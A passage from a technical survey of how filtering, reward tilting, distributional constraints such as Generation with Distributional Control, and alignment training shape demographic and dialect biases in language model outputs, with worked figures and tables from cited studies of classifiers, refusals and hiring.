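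When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the filtered model still appeared more toxic in reply to African American English when scored automatically, with a toxic text in 22% of cases against 14% for the other dialect. But human raters found similar levels for both dialects, so some of the apparent unfairness came from the automatic scoring.

### Which methods restrict

Of these procedures, only drawing again until a text passes restricts the model exactly. The output filter of Welbl and colleagues comes close. It keeps the original odds among passing texts and returns a failing text only when all four draws fail. If a is the acceptance rate, this happens (1 − a)⁴ of the time, or about 6% when a is one half.

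Returning the least toxic of ten texts is quite different from applying a threshold, though Xu and colleagues also call it filtering. A text is returned only if the other nine score worse. Take two texts that the base model finds equally likely, one less toxic than 90% of its output by the classifier's score and the other less toxic than 50%. Their chances of scoring better than nine other texts are 0.9⁹ and 0.5⁹, so the first is about 198 times as likely to be returned, though both may be entirely acceptable. If the classifier scores one dialect slightly worse than another, this selection enlarges the difference, where a threshold might have treated both dialects the same.

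Filtering the training data would amount to restriction if the new model matched its data perfectly. In practice the match is close but not exact. After Welbl and colleagues removed all documents scoring above 0.1 for toxicity, the loss on documents below 0.1 rose from 2.30 to 2.32, whereas exact restriction would have lowered it very slightly. PPLM, GeDi and further training on nontoxic comments only steer the model, because they make toxic text less likely without keeping the relative odds of the remaining texts fixed.

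### How a biased filter can hide from perplexity

Large rises in perplexity show that something has gone wrong, but small ones are no proof of fairness. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this with a slightly leaky filter. It accepts every passing text, and accepts each failing text with a small probability ε, so that the procedure cannot run forever. Write c(y) for the probability that the filter accepts text y. The resulting distribution is

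p_c(y) = p(y) × c(y) / Z,

where Z is the average of c(y) over the base model's texts. Since Z is at most 1 and c(y) is at least ε, every text keeps at least ε times its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

loss per token after filtering ≤ loss per token before + (−ln ε)/n.

As printed in the paper's appendix, the algorithm accepts texts that score above the threshold. A toxicity filter should accept texts that score below it, but the proof works in either direction.

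Suppose instead that the filter fails every biography of a woman and that ε is one in a hundred million. The share of women falls from 30% to about one in 230 million, so in practice the model never writes about a female surgeon. Yet −ln ε is only 18.4, so the loss on a 500-token biography can rise by at most 0.037 per token. A model with a loss of 2.40 would go to 2.44, and its perplexity on biographies of women would rise by less than 4%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for noise.

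The bound is loose because the filter's penalty applies once per document, while perplexity spreads it over all the tokens. The bound also depends very weakly on ε, since lowering ε from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million makes the exclusion ten thousand times as severe but only doubles the permitted rise in loss. Short texts spread the penalty over fewer tokens, but even for a 20-token tweet, a leaky filter would need an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ to raise perplexity 4.3-fold. Steering is therefore the more likely source of the increases that Xu and colleagues measured.

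Xu and colleagues report no perplexity for their own output filter because it acts after generation and leaves the model's perplexity unchanged. The filter does, however, change the distribution of texts that reach the user. The direct test is to sample many answers, count how many belong to each group, and measure the filter's acceptance rate for each.

### Uneven errors in current classifiers

Classifiers have improved a good deal since 2021, but some of the old errors persist. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they still relied heavily on identity terms. They flagged dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and missed hateful messages that named no group. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which someone recalls that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small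 general-purpose models, flagged it as harmful, while Gemma-2-9B did not.

Newer models make the same mistake. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed a written policy and labelled 41% of non-hateful posts mentioning the tracked groups as hate speech. A learned decision guide cut this to 17%. The model's overall accuracy at finding hate speech also improved, so it was not simply letting more posts through. The sample was only 137 posts, and the remaining errors were still uneven.

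In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite the same image prompts in five varieties of English, then ran them through three safety filters. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged harmless prompts in Indian English about as often as in Standard American English, and those in Jamaican English less often. Random typing errors had almost no effect, so the filter was responding to features of the dialects and not merely to unfamiliar spelling. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety.

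In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and outputs, on sentences from the web. All three guardrails flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. These rates come from sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, so they overstate how much ordinary text the guardrails reject. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91% of the sentences the guardrails flagged, but the researchers had filled that sample with cases on which the systems disagreed.

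Converting some of these rates with the group-share formula shows how differently the classifiers would shift a collection like the one they were tested on:

| Classifier | Groups compared | Share flagged | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, policy only | Non-hateful posts mentioning African people / women | 60.9% / 13.8% | 0.45 |
| The same, with the learned guide | As above | 34.8% / 0% | 0.65 |
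| NSFW-T | Harmless prompts in Chicano / Standard American English | 43.8% / 15.6% | 0.67 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | As above | 0.2% / 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pre-flagged sentences about women / men | 30.1% / 19.4% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3Guard | Pre-flagged sentences about transgender / cisgender people | 68.3% / 43.6% | 0.56 |

The good result for OpenAI's service covers only harmless prompts. It caught 30% of harmful prompts in Standard American English and about 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that systems wrongly flag a community's speech and fail to protect that community for the same reason, which is that they judge a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was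 worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. One system had its highest rates of both kinds of error in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, and the team has not yet tested its claim that a system built around behaviour would do better.

There is good evidence that balanced training data can close the gap for a given classifier. When Kim, Choi and Kim trained a filter on Standard American English alone, its false-alarm rates on the dialects and on the standard differed by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties reduced the difference to zero. Real collections of labelled dialect text are rarely that balanced, and balancing them doesn't change real differences in how often each group's texts are unacceptable.

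Refusal rates also differ between groups. A refusal leaves the user with no answer, unlike a filter that draws again until it finds an acceptable one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts referring to Jewish people, and that disparities between groups were often much larger in small models than in leading ones. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims in every model tested.

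Dialect seems to matter less here than stated identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models the same sentence openings to complete, with the user either stating a race or nationality or writing the request in dialect. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. The difference nearly vanished when the request was in African American English and the user stated no identity. The paper describes dialect as a way past the safety training, but its counts suggest that stating the identity made most of the difference. Nearly all the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 116 of these when the request was in dialect, 95 when it was in plain standard English, and 630 when the user said he was Black. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

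The same biases can enter through a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, and often scored it lower. Under a graded reward, even a small gap in scores shifts the odds between acceptable texts, as the 0.02 gap between biographies of men and women did.

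## Biases that appear only across many outputs

Even if a filter made no mistakes and rejected the same fraction of every group's texts, the surgeon biographies it accepted would still be mostly about men, because the base model writes mostly about men. A reader who found few women in a thousand of these biographies could reasonably object, even if each one was courteous and accurate.

Khalifa and colleagues call a requirement on each output, such as "every text must be about sport", a pointwise constraint. They call a requirement on the statistics of all outputs, such as "half of the texts must mention a female character", a distributional constraint. Replacing the latter with a pointwise constraint that every text mention a female character would only create the opposite bias.

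### Why a yes-or-no filter cannot meet a quota

A filter that accepts every acceptable biography and no others keeps the ratio of men to women at 63 to 18, or 3.5 to 1. Also accepting the unacceptable biographies of women would only change the ratio to 63 to 30. To reach an even split, the filter has to reject 45 of every 63 acceptable biographies of men.

The distance from the base model depends on how the filter chooses which acceptable biographies of men to reject. A fixed rule, such as rejecting male surgeons whose surnames fall in some part of the alphabet, would make most of these biographies impossible. The result would be the base model restricted to a set with a probability of 0.36, which is ln(1/0.36) = 1.02 nats from the base model. A random filter could instead accept every acceptable biography of a woman, and each acceptable biography of a man with probability 2/7. All the acceptable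 texts then remain possible, the odds within each sex do not change, and the result is only 0.395 nats from the base model. This filter needs 2.8 draws per biography on average, compared with 1.23 for the plain filter.

A graded reward can have the same effect. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) write in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that distributional preferences "cannot be expressed as a function of a single sample". That is true of the preference itself, but a bonus on single texts can still produce the desired statistics once someone has measured the model's skew. For an even split under KL-regularised reinforcement learning at β = 0.1, every acceptable biography of a woman needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 3.5, or about 0.125. A bonus of 0.25 would make 78% of the biographies about women, and with no KL penalty any bonus would make all of them about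 women. Nobody could work out the right bonus by reading one biography, because it depends on how often the base model writes about each sex.

Both methods treat acceptable answers unequally. Two equally good biographies that had the same probability under the base model now have different probabilities, only because of the surgeon's sex. Anyone who wants the quota has to accept this, and the remaining choice is how to keep the other changes small.

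### Generation with Distributional Control

Khalifa and colleagues developed a general method for this called Generation with Distributional Control. The developer first writes a feature, a function φ that gives each text a number. For example, a yes-or-no feature could be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The feature's average over the model's outputs is called a moment, and in this example it is the share of texts about women. A moment constraint fixes that average, at 0.5 for an even split or at 1 for a pointwise constraint. Features can also be graded, like a classifier's score for how positive a text is.

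Many distributions can satisfy a given set of constraints. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which is the restricted distribution when the constraints are pointwise. Their rule generalises the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The two are equivalent when the base model assigns every text the same probability.

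The closest distribution has the form

q(y) = p(y) × exp[λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …] / Z,

where each λ is a weight for one feature and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential tilting again, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward. If there is only one yes-or-no feature, the formula multiplies the probability of every text that has the feature by the same factor, e^λ, and then rescales. To move the share of such texts from s to t, that factor must be

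e^λ = [t/(1 − t)] / [s/(1 − s)].

A pointwise constraint has t = 1, so its λ is infinite, but in practice a large finite weight comes close enough.

For the surgeons, start from the restricted distribution, with 22.2% women. The odds of women against men are 2 to 7 and should be 1 to 1, so the factor is 3.5. The additional divergence is

½ ln(0.5/0.222) + ½ ln(0.5/0.778) = 0.185 nats.

That 0.1846 nats and the 0.2107 nats for restriction add up to exactly the 0.3953 nats for an even split. Khalifa and colleagues call the general rule a Pythagorean identity, because the divergences add like the squares of the sides of a right-angled triangle.

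They also prove that a developer can add constraints one at a time. Starting from a distribution that already satisfies the old constraints gives the same distribution as starting again from the base model, provided that the result satisfies the old and new constraints together. A gender quota, for example, has to hold for the biographies that remain after filtering. Suppose a developer first balances all the base model's biographies, acceptable or not, at 50% women, and then applies the filter, which accepts 90% of the biographies of men and 60% of those of women. Out of every 100 biographies, 45 of men and 30 of women remain, so men are back at 60%.

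With several features, or graded ones, there is usually no simple formula for the weights, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate them. They draw a large sample from the base model (20,000 texts for the biographies). For any trial values of λ, they compute each feature's average over the sample, counting each text exp(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …) times. They then adjust the λs until these weighted averages are close to the targets. The base model writes no new text during the adjustment, so if no text in the sample has some feature, no weight can raise that feature's share above zero.

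The weights define the target distribution but do not generate text from it. With a few yes-or-no features, one could use a random filter, as for the surgeons, but it would discard drafts for every answer. Khalifa and colleagues instead train a copy of the base model to approximate the target. They draw texts from a proposal model, initially the base model, and raise each text's probability under the copy in proportion to the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it replaces the proposal. Rare but wanted texts then appear more often, which speeds up training.

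### The biography experiments

To test for bias, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They judged whether a text was about a woman by the share of female pronouns in it. By that measure, only 7.4% of the biographies the model generated were about women, compared with the 18.6% they cite for English Wikipedia.

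With a target of 50%, the share of women rose from 7.4% to 36.7% according to the paper's table and appendix, or to 35.6% according to its main text. Reaching 50% would have meant multiplying the odds by 12.5, and reaching 36.7% meant multiplying them by 7.3. Training may not explain all of the shortfall. The researchers stopped adjusting the weights once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single constraint allows a miss of almost ten percentage points, so they would have accepted a target distribution with just over 40% women.

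Another experiment set four quotas at once, for professions identified by word lists. Science rose from 1.5% of biographies to about 20%, against a target of 40%. Art, which had the same target, rose from about 10% to 31.6%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%, and business stayed near 10%.

Four more experiments combined a pointwise constraint, that every biography be about someone in a given profession, with the quota of 50% women:

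| Required profession | Biographies in that profession | Biographies of women |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Neither kind of constraint was fully met, and science fell furthest short on both. Scientists were only 1.2% of the original biographies in this comparison, so a training batch of 2,048 texts would at first have contained about 25 of them. About two of those would have been women if the 7.4% figure applied to scientists. But that figure covers all professions together, so the size of the improvement within each one is unknown.

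Go and colleagues repeated the experiment on women in science with other measures of the distance between the trained model and its target. Training with any of these measures brought the model closer to the target than the original method did. The measure that satisfied the constraints best penalises the model mainly for writing texts that are unlikely under the target, and it seemed to make the outputs somewhat less varied.

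Another experiment constrained an average instead of a share. A classifier scored how favourably GPT-2's sentences portrayed a religious group, and the average was 0.385 for sentences about Muslims and 0.568 for sentences about Christians. Training aimed to raise the average for Muslims to 0.568, and it increased the ratio of the Muslim average to the Christian average from 0.68 to 0.80. A filter on single texts would miss this bias too, because some people of every religion behave badly, and a sentence that portrays one Muslim unfavourably may be acceptable.

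### Calibrating a larger model

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use two newer training methods to approach the same closest distribution. The first estimates the weights much as Khalifa and colleagues do, then uses the weighted features as the reward in ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The second skips the estimation and minimises the squared distance between the model's averages and the targets, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The squared distance hardly changes near the targets, but the penalty still pulls the model back towards the base model, so the second method always stops a little short of the targets. A smaller penalty brings it closer.

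The reference model in the language-model experiment was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers asked for short children's stories about a character with a given profession. Of the stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", 18% featured a woman, although 41% of American lawyers in 2024 were women. Prompting for male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance, but it remained substantial.

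They then trained the model on eight professions at once, requiring gender parity separately for each. They measured imbalance as the difference between the numbers of male and female characters, divided by their sum. The method without estimated weights reduced this imbalance by up to 94%. The method of Khalifa and colleagues, run on the same model, reduced it by about 81%, and the reward version reduced it by slightly more. The most successful model also diverged most from the original, though by less than 0.01 nats per token on average, and the researchers saw no loss of quality in sample stories.

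Separate quotas for each profession improve on a single overall quota, which could make the total even while leaving nearly every profession lopsided. Multiplying the odds of a woman by the same factor in every profession doesn't change the professions' odds relative to each other. With the factor of 12.5 that would have balanced the Wikipedia biographies overall, a profession with 20% women would go to 76%, and one with 2% women would go to only 20%.

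The results also depend heavily on how the program detects a character's gender. It checked whether the second sentence began with a pronoun, and if not, it looked for a title or a first name in the opening sentence. It counted all other cases as unknown. Of the four sample stories printed for a trained model, two are about a doctor and a lawyer who are both named Sam. Each is called "he" later on, in a sentence that the program did not check, so their classification depended on a list of names. Four stories are too few to estimate the overall shares, but a model could meet a quota of this kind partly by choosing names that the program cannot classify. The researchers describe the detector as a proof of concept.

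The problems grow with the number of quotas and the rarity of what they concern. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the method without estimated weights removed most of the error for up to a thousand quotas at once, but the weights for the other method usually could not be computed above 30 quotas. When the task was to halve the frequency of something that occurred once in a thousand outputs, both methods removed only about half of the error. Training an image generator to produce six kinds of wild animal more evenly cut the error by two thirds, but about 8% of its pictures then showed some other animal, and some blended several animals.

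### Deciding the attribute first

Another way to produce the even split of surgeons is to toss a coin to choose the sex, then draw biographies until an acceptable one about a person of that sex appears. The odds within each sex remain the base model's, so the result is exactly the tilted distribution. This method takes about 3.6 draws on average, more than the random filter, because half the time the coin calls for a woman's biography, which the base model produces less often.

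If a developer skips the coin and tells the model to write about women half the time, the model probably won't match that proportion reliably. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw from 15 distributions, with a thousand separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. One distribution was a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a model passes that test if its share of heads in a thousand tosses is within about 3.7 percentage points of 70%. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all thousand numbers in one reply, where they could take their earlier answers into account, but users who each ask for one biography are making separate requests.

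The same failure appeared in a more practical task, where six of the models wrote descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator. They had instructions to match the American population in gender and race, but they systematically missed the stated shares. A program can correct the shares by making the random choice itself and then explicitly asking for a man or a woman. However, this does not guarantee the base model's odds within each group, because the words "a woman surgeon" in a prompt may bring out different biographies from the ones the model would have written about women unasked.

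In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) add a special token for each value of an attribute, such as one for male and one for female, and train the model to draw one of these tokens at random before it writes anything else. One part of the training sets each token's probability to the share of outputs that should have that value. Another part rewards text that matches its token and penalises text that does not. They tested the method on four models with between one and eight billion parameters, using 39 occupations in Britain and the United States, with gender, race and sentiment as the attributes.

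Their measure of error is the average gap between the share of each attribute value and its target, over 100 answers per occupation. For gender with an even target, an error of 0.3 means that a typical occupation splits 80 to 20. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with even targets throughout:

| Method | Gender, short answers (UK) | Race, short answers | Sentiment, short answers | Gender, stories (UK) | Sentiment, stories |
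|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.405 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.444 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Further training on balanced examples | 0.080 | 0.123 | 0.162 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.364 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Steering tokens | 0.046 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The steering tokens' score of 0.046 is about the best this test can measure, because even a fair coin tossed 100 times misses an even split by 0.040 on average. When the prompt stated the target, the model gave the same sentiment every time, which produced a score of 0.444, the worst possible for three equally likely values.

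Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 0.500 on gender, which means each occupation got only men or only women. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such methods are mode-seeking and converge on a single best response. In theory, however, if half the pairs prefer a man and half prefer a woman, neither sex has a higher reward, and the optimum keeps the reference model's odds. The collapse therefore looks more like a failure of the training than a property of the optimum.

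None of the methods changed the gender balance in stories much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's associations between jobs and genders become harder to override as texts get longer. But Smith and colleagues did balance stories of up to 200 tokens, so length cannot be the whole explanation. During training, Smith and colleagues measured the gender of the character in the finished story, whereas a steering token affects the story only if the model follows it. For example, if a story features a woman 30% of the time after the female token and 10% after the male one, drawing each token exactly half the time still gives only 20% women.

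### Choosing the feature and the figure

All these methods begin with a person who names a feature and chooses a number for it, and the mathematics doesn't determine that number. For the Wikipedia biographies, candidates include Wikipedia's own 18.6% and an even split. Moving the model from 7.4% to 18.6% would require a divergence of only 0.07 nats, compared with 0.65 for 50%, but a smaller divergence doesn't make Wikipedia's proportions fairer. Jiang and colleagues think real-world figures suit uses such as medical diagnosis, where accurate statistics matter, and warn that copying them elsewhere can reinforce existing inequities. They leave the choice to each application. For simplicity, they also treat gender as having two values, which is another choice about the feature.

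The base model does not reliably reproduce real-world figures. Women make up 21% of software developers in the United States, but a model without any intervention made 8% of the software developers in its outputs women. So a model developer who only wants accurate proportions may still need a quota.

A quota changes the relative sizes of the groups, so a feature it doesn't mention can become more or less common across all the biographies even though its frequency within each group stays the same. Suppose two thirds of the acceptable biographies of women and a tenth of those of men open with the surgeon's family. Before the quota, 23% of all biographies would open that way, and afterwards 38% would. A developer who counted only men and women would report success and miss this increase. A further constraint could correct the pattern, but only after someone had noticed it and written a program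 to detect it.

Constraints may also fail to carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Smith and colleagues tested their trained model on six professions not used in training. Four became significantly more balanced, and two became less balanced. Jiang and colleagues trained on British occupations and tested on American ones. With an even target, the two Qwen models had errors of 0.050 and 0.061, about the same as when they trained on the American list. The two Llama models had errors of 0.134 and 0.120, much better than with no intervention but worse than with plain training on balanced examples. Both tests changed the occupation but not the form of the request, so they are fairly easy tests of whether a quota learned on one task would hold on another.

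## Biases and framings that remain after alignment training

A quota corrects a skew only if someone measures the skew and asks for its removal, and ordinary alignment training has no such step. Developers first train a base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then apply Direct Preference Optimization or reinforcement learning. In most of this training, answers are judged one at a time. If the judgements were only pass or fail, the optimal model under a KL penalty would drop the offensive answers and keep the base model's relative probabilities for the rest.

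Actual alignment training can depart from this prediction in either direction. Rewards usually score outputs by degree rather than just accepting or rejecting them, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples in which some outputs are more common than others. A bias in a finished model may therefore be inherited or new, and the only way to tell is to measure the same model before and after alignment training. Few companies publish the base versions of their best models, so most usable comparisons come from smaller, open models.

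### Odds between sentences

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and one describing it as full of diligent people. They recorded which sentence each model gave a higher probability, following three sizes of OLMo 2, a fully open model family, through pretraining and every later stage. In the smallest model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then levelled off. Later training barely changed the overall score.

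The preference seems to come from the training text. It tended to be stronger for pairs whose stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training corpus, and this correlation was already present after 2,000 training steps. *How far can bias go?* (2024) likewise found that imbalances in pretraining data carried over into a model's outputs and became larger there.

Yahia and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three models with one to one and a half billion parameters. For stereotypes about professions, the average log-odds rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Odds of 2 to 1 would become about 2.2 to 1 after the largest rise and 1.9 to 1 after the fall. The researchers disrupted a model's stereotyped preference by scrambling its internal representation of the group in the sentence. Copying activations from the tuned model into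 the base model restored the preference about as well as the base model's own activations did. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned model also restored it.

The stereotypes evidently remain in the model after alignment training, but not quite in the way the theory predicts. A good filter would reject many of the stereotyped sentences, so restricting the model to acceptable outputs would have cut their probability to zero. The benchmarks score standalone sentences, whereas alignment training mostly rewards replies to users, so the scores do not measure how often a user would see these stereotypes.

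In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models praised their own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the tuned models did.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. To find out where models get them, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Each score ranges from −1 to 1 and compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing a biasing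 element.

Models built on the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. A score of 0.104 is low, however, so the groups overlap a good deal. The pretrained models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment cannot separate those differences from the effect of the pretraining text.

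The raw scores complicate the idea that a model inherits these biases from its base model. The table gives the scores for the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Test | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
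| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the base scores are close to zero, so a tuned model that had kept its base model's odds would have scored close to zero too. Instead, each model inherited from pretraining a disposition to develop certain biases when it was trained to follow instructions. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias. It is a looser kind of inheritance than the preserved odds of the restricted distribution, and the formula for those odds doesn't describe it.

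*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a similar contrast for misleading cues in a prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer. Four of five base models changed their answers to follow a cue only 0.2% to 4% as often as their aligned versions did. The bias was weakly present in the base models' activations and three to five times stronger after alignment. A filter on a base model's answers would therefore have had few such errors to let through, whereas alignment training made them common.

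### When the prompt names a group

How much social bias a model shows depends heavily on how the test refers to the group. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4, which showed no bias on three standard benchmarks, and then gave models a word-association task adapted from psychology. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), the model has to assign words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" to either John or Sara. Most of the models that had passed the explicit tests made stereotyped assignments, although ChatGPT readily pointed out the bias when questioned about its answer. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to transgender people and again found no explicit bias but a fairly consistent implicit one.

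Both studies concern finished models, so they leave the origin of the associations open. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. On explicit questions, alignment reduced the rate of bias against Black people from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the association task, it made the model more likely to connect "black" with negativity, guilt and weapons. But when the prompts used names typical of each race instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model made the biased association only 38.5% of the time, below an even split. The paper's explanation is that the aligned model read the ambiguous words as colours, so they did not activate its training about race.

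Dialect is another indirect sign of race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that models showing little overt prejudice when a prompt mentioned race were substantially prejudiced against speakers of African American English. The effect was especially clear in models trained with human feedback. This fits the pattern in refusals, where a stated identity changed a model's behaviour far more than dialect did.

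When a prompt names a group, training can push a model past neutrality into favouring that group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had about 500 people per survey rate individuals from short descriptions, and gave the same task to eleven models, including five base models and their tuned versions. German respondents kept more social distance from Muslims and from people from mostly Muslim countries. Some models did the opposite, and rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. These reversals were strongest in the tuned models, which still showed negative biases on less explicit tests. The survey method is meant to reveal prejudices that people hide, but Weeber and colleagues conclude that it does not do this with language models.

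### A bias that reinforcement learning reduced

The best evidence against simple inheritance comes from OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. If it suggested nursing to a user called Mary and medicine to a user called John when both asked for career advice, a judge who saw the responses one at a time would pass both, because either suggestion is acceptable. The researchers therefore gave models the same real prompts under male and female names and had GPT-4o compare the two responses. They measured how often the difference fitted a harmful stereotype, minus how often it reversed one. GPT-4o's ratings for gender correlated closely with those of human raters (0.86).

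The researchers compared the final versions of four models with the versions before reinforcement learning on 19 types of task. Ratings fell on every task, to about a fifth of their earlier level according to the line of best fit. Training on human preferences for single answers had apparently removed most of the bias, even though the bias can't be seen in a single answer. But the earlier versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show what the pretrained models would have done. The researchers also say that other measures taken after fine-tuning may have contributed to the fall.

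The formula for graded rewards suggests how reinforcement learning can remove a difference between the answers a model gives to different users. When asked "What is 44:4" before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told Anthony that it concerned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model gave both of them the quotient, 11. If the correct answer scores far above the others, it takes nearly all the probability under either name, so the relative odds of the two wrong answers have little effect on the output.

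When many answers are equally good, no single answer wins. Suppose a model favours an adventure story over a domestic one by 2 to 1 for Anthony, and the domestic story by 2 to 1 for Melissa. If both stories earn the same reward, the optimum keeps both sets of odds. The remaining stereotypes were indeed concentrated in open-ended writing. On randomly chosen chats, every final model had a stereotype rate below 0.1%. On requests for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and below 1% for the newer models, though still higher than on ordinary chats.

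### Biases that training created or enlarged

Training can also shift a model's odds in ways that an even-handed filter would not. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts left the workers' gender open, and a classifier inferred it from the stories. The base model already tended to make more workers female than American labour statistics would suggest. The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

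By the group-share formula, restriction could multiply the odds of a story being about a woman by 3.14 only if the filter accepted stories about women 3.14 times as often as stories about men. There is no good reason for a filter to favor women this much in harmless stories about working life. The fine-tuning data do not explain the change either, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. However, the base model cannot follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may account for some of the change.

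The stereotypes about which jobs women do remained after this shift. Training changed the overall balance of women and men but roughly preserved the base model's ranking of occupations by share of women, much as a single overall quota would. Not every model shifted in this direction, as the instruction-trained Gemma 2 still put few women in its children's stories about lawyers.

Hiring decisions show a similar enlargement. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave models profiles of job candidates with stated qualifications and demographics, covering 177 occupations. Ten of the tuned models had a matching base model. From the changes that the paper reports for these pairs, we can work out approximate hiring rates relative to otherwise identical candidates:

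| Comparison | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Black against White candidates | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | 3% lower | 8% lower |

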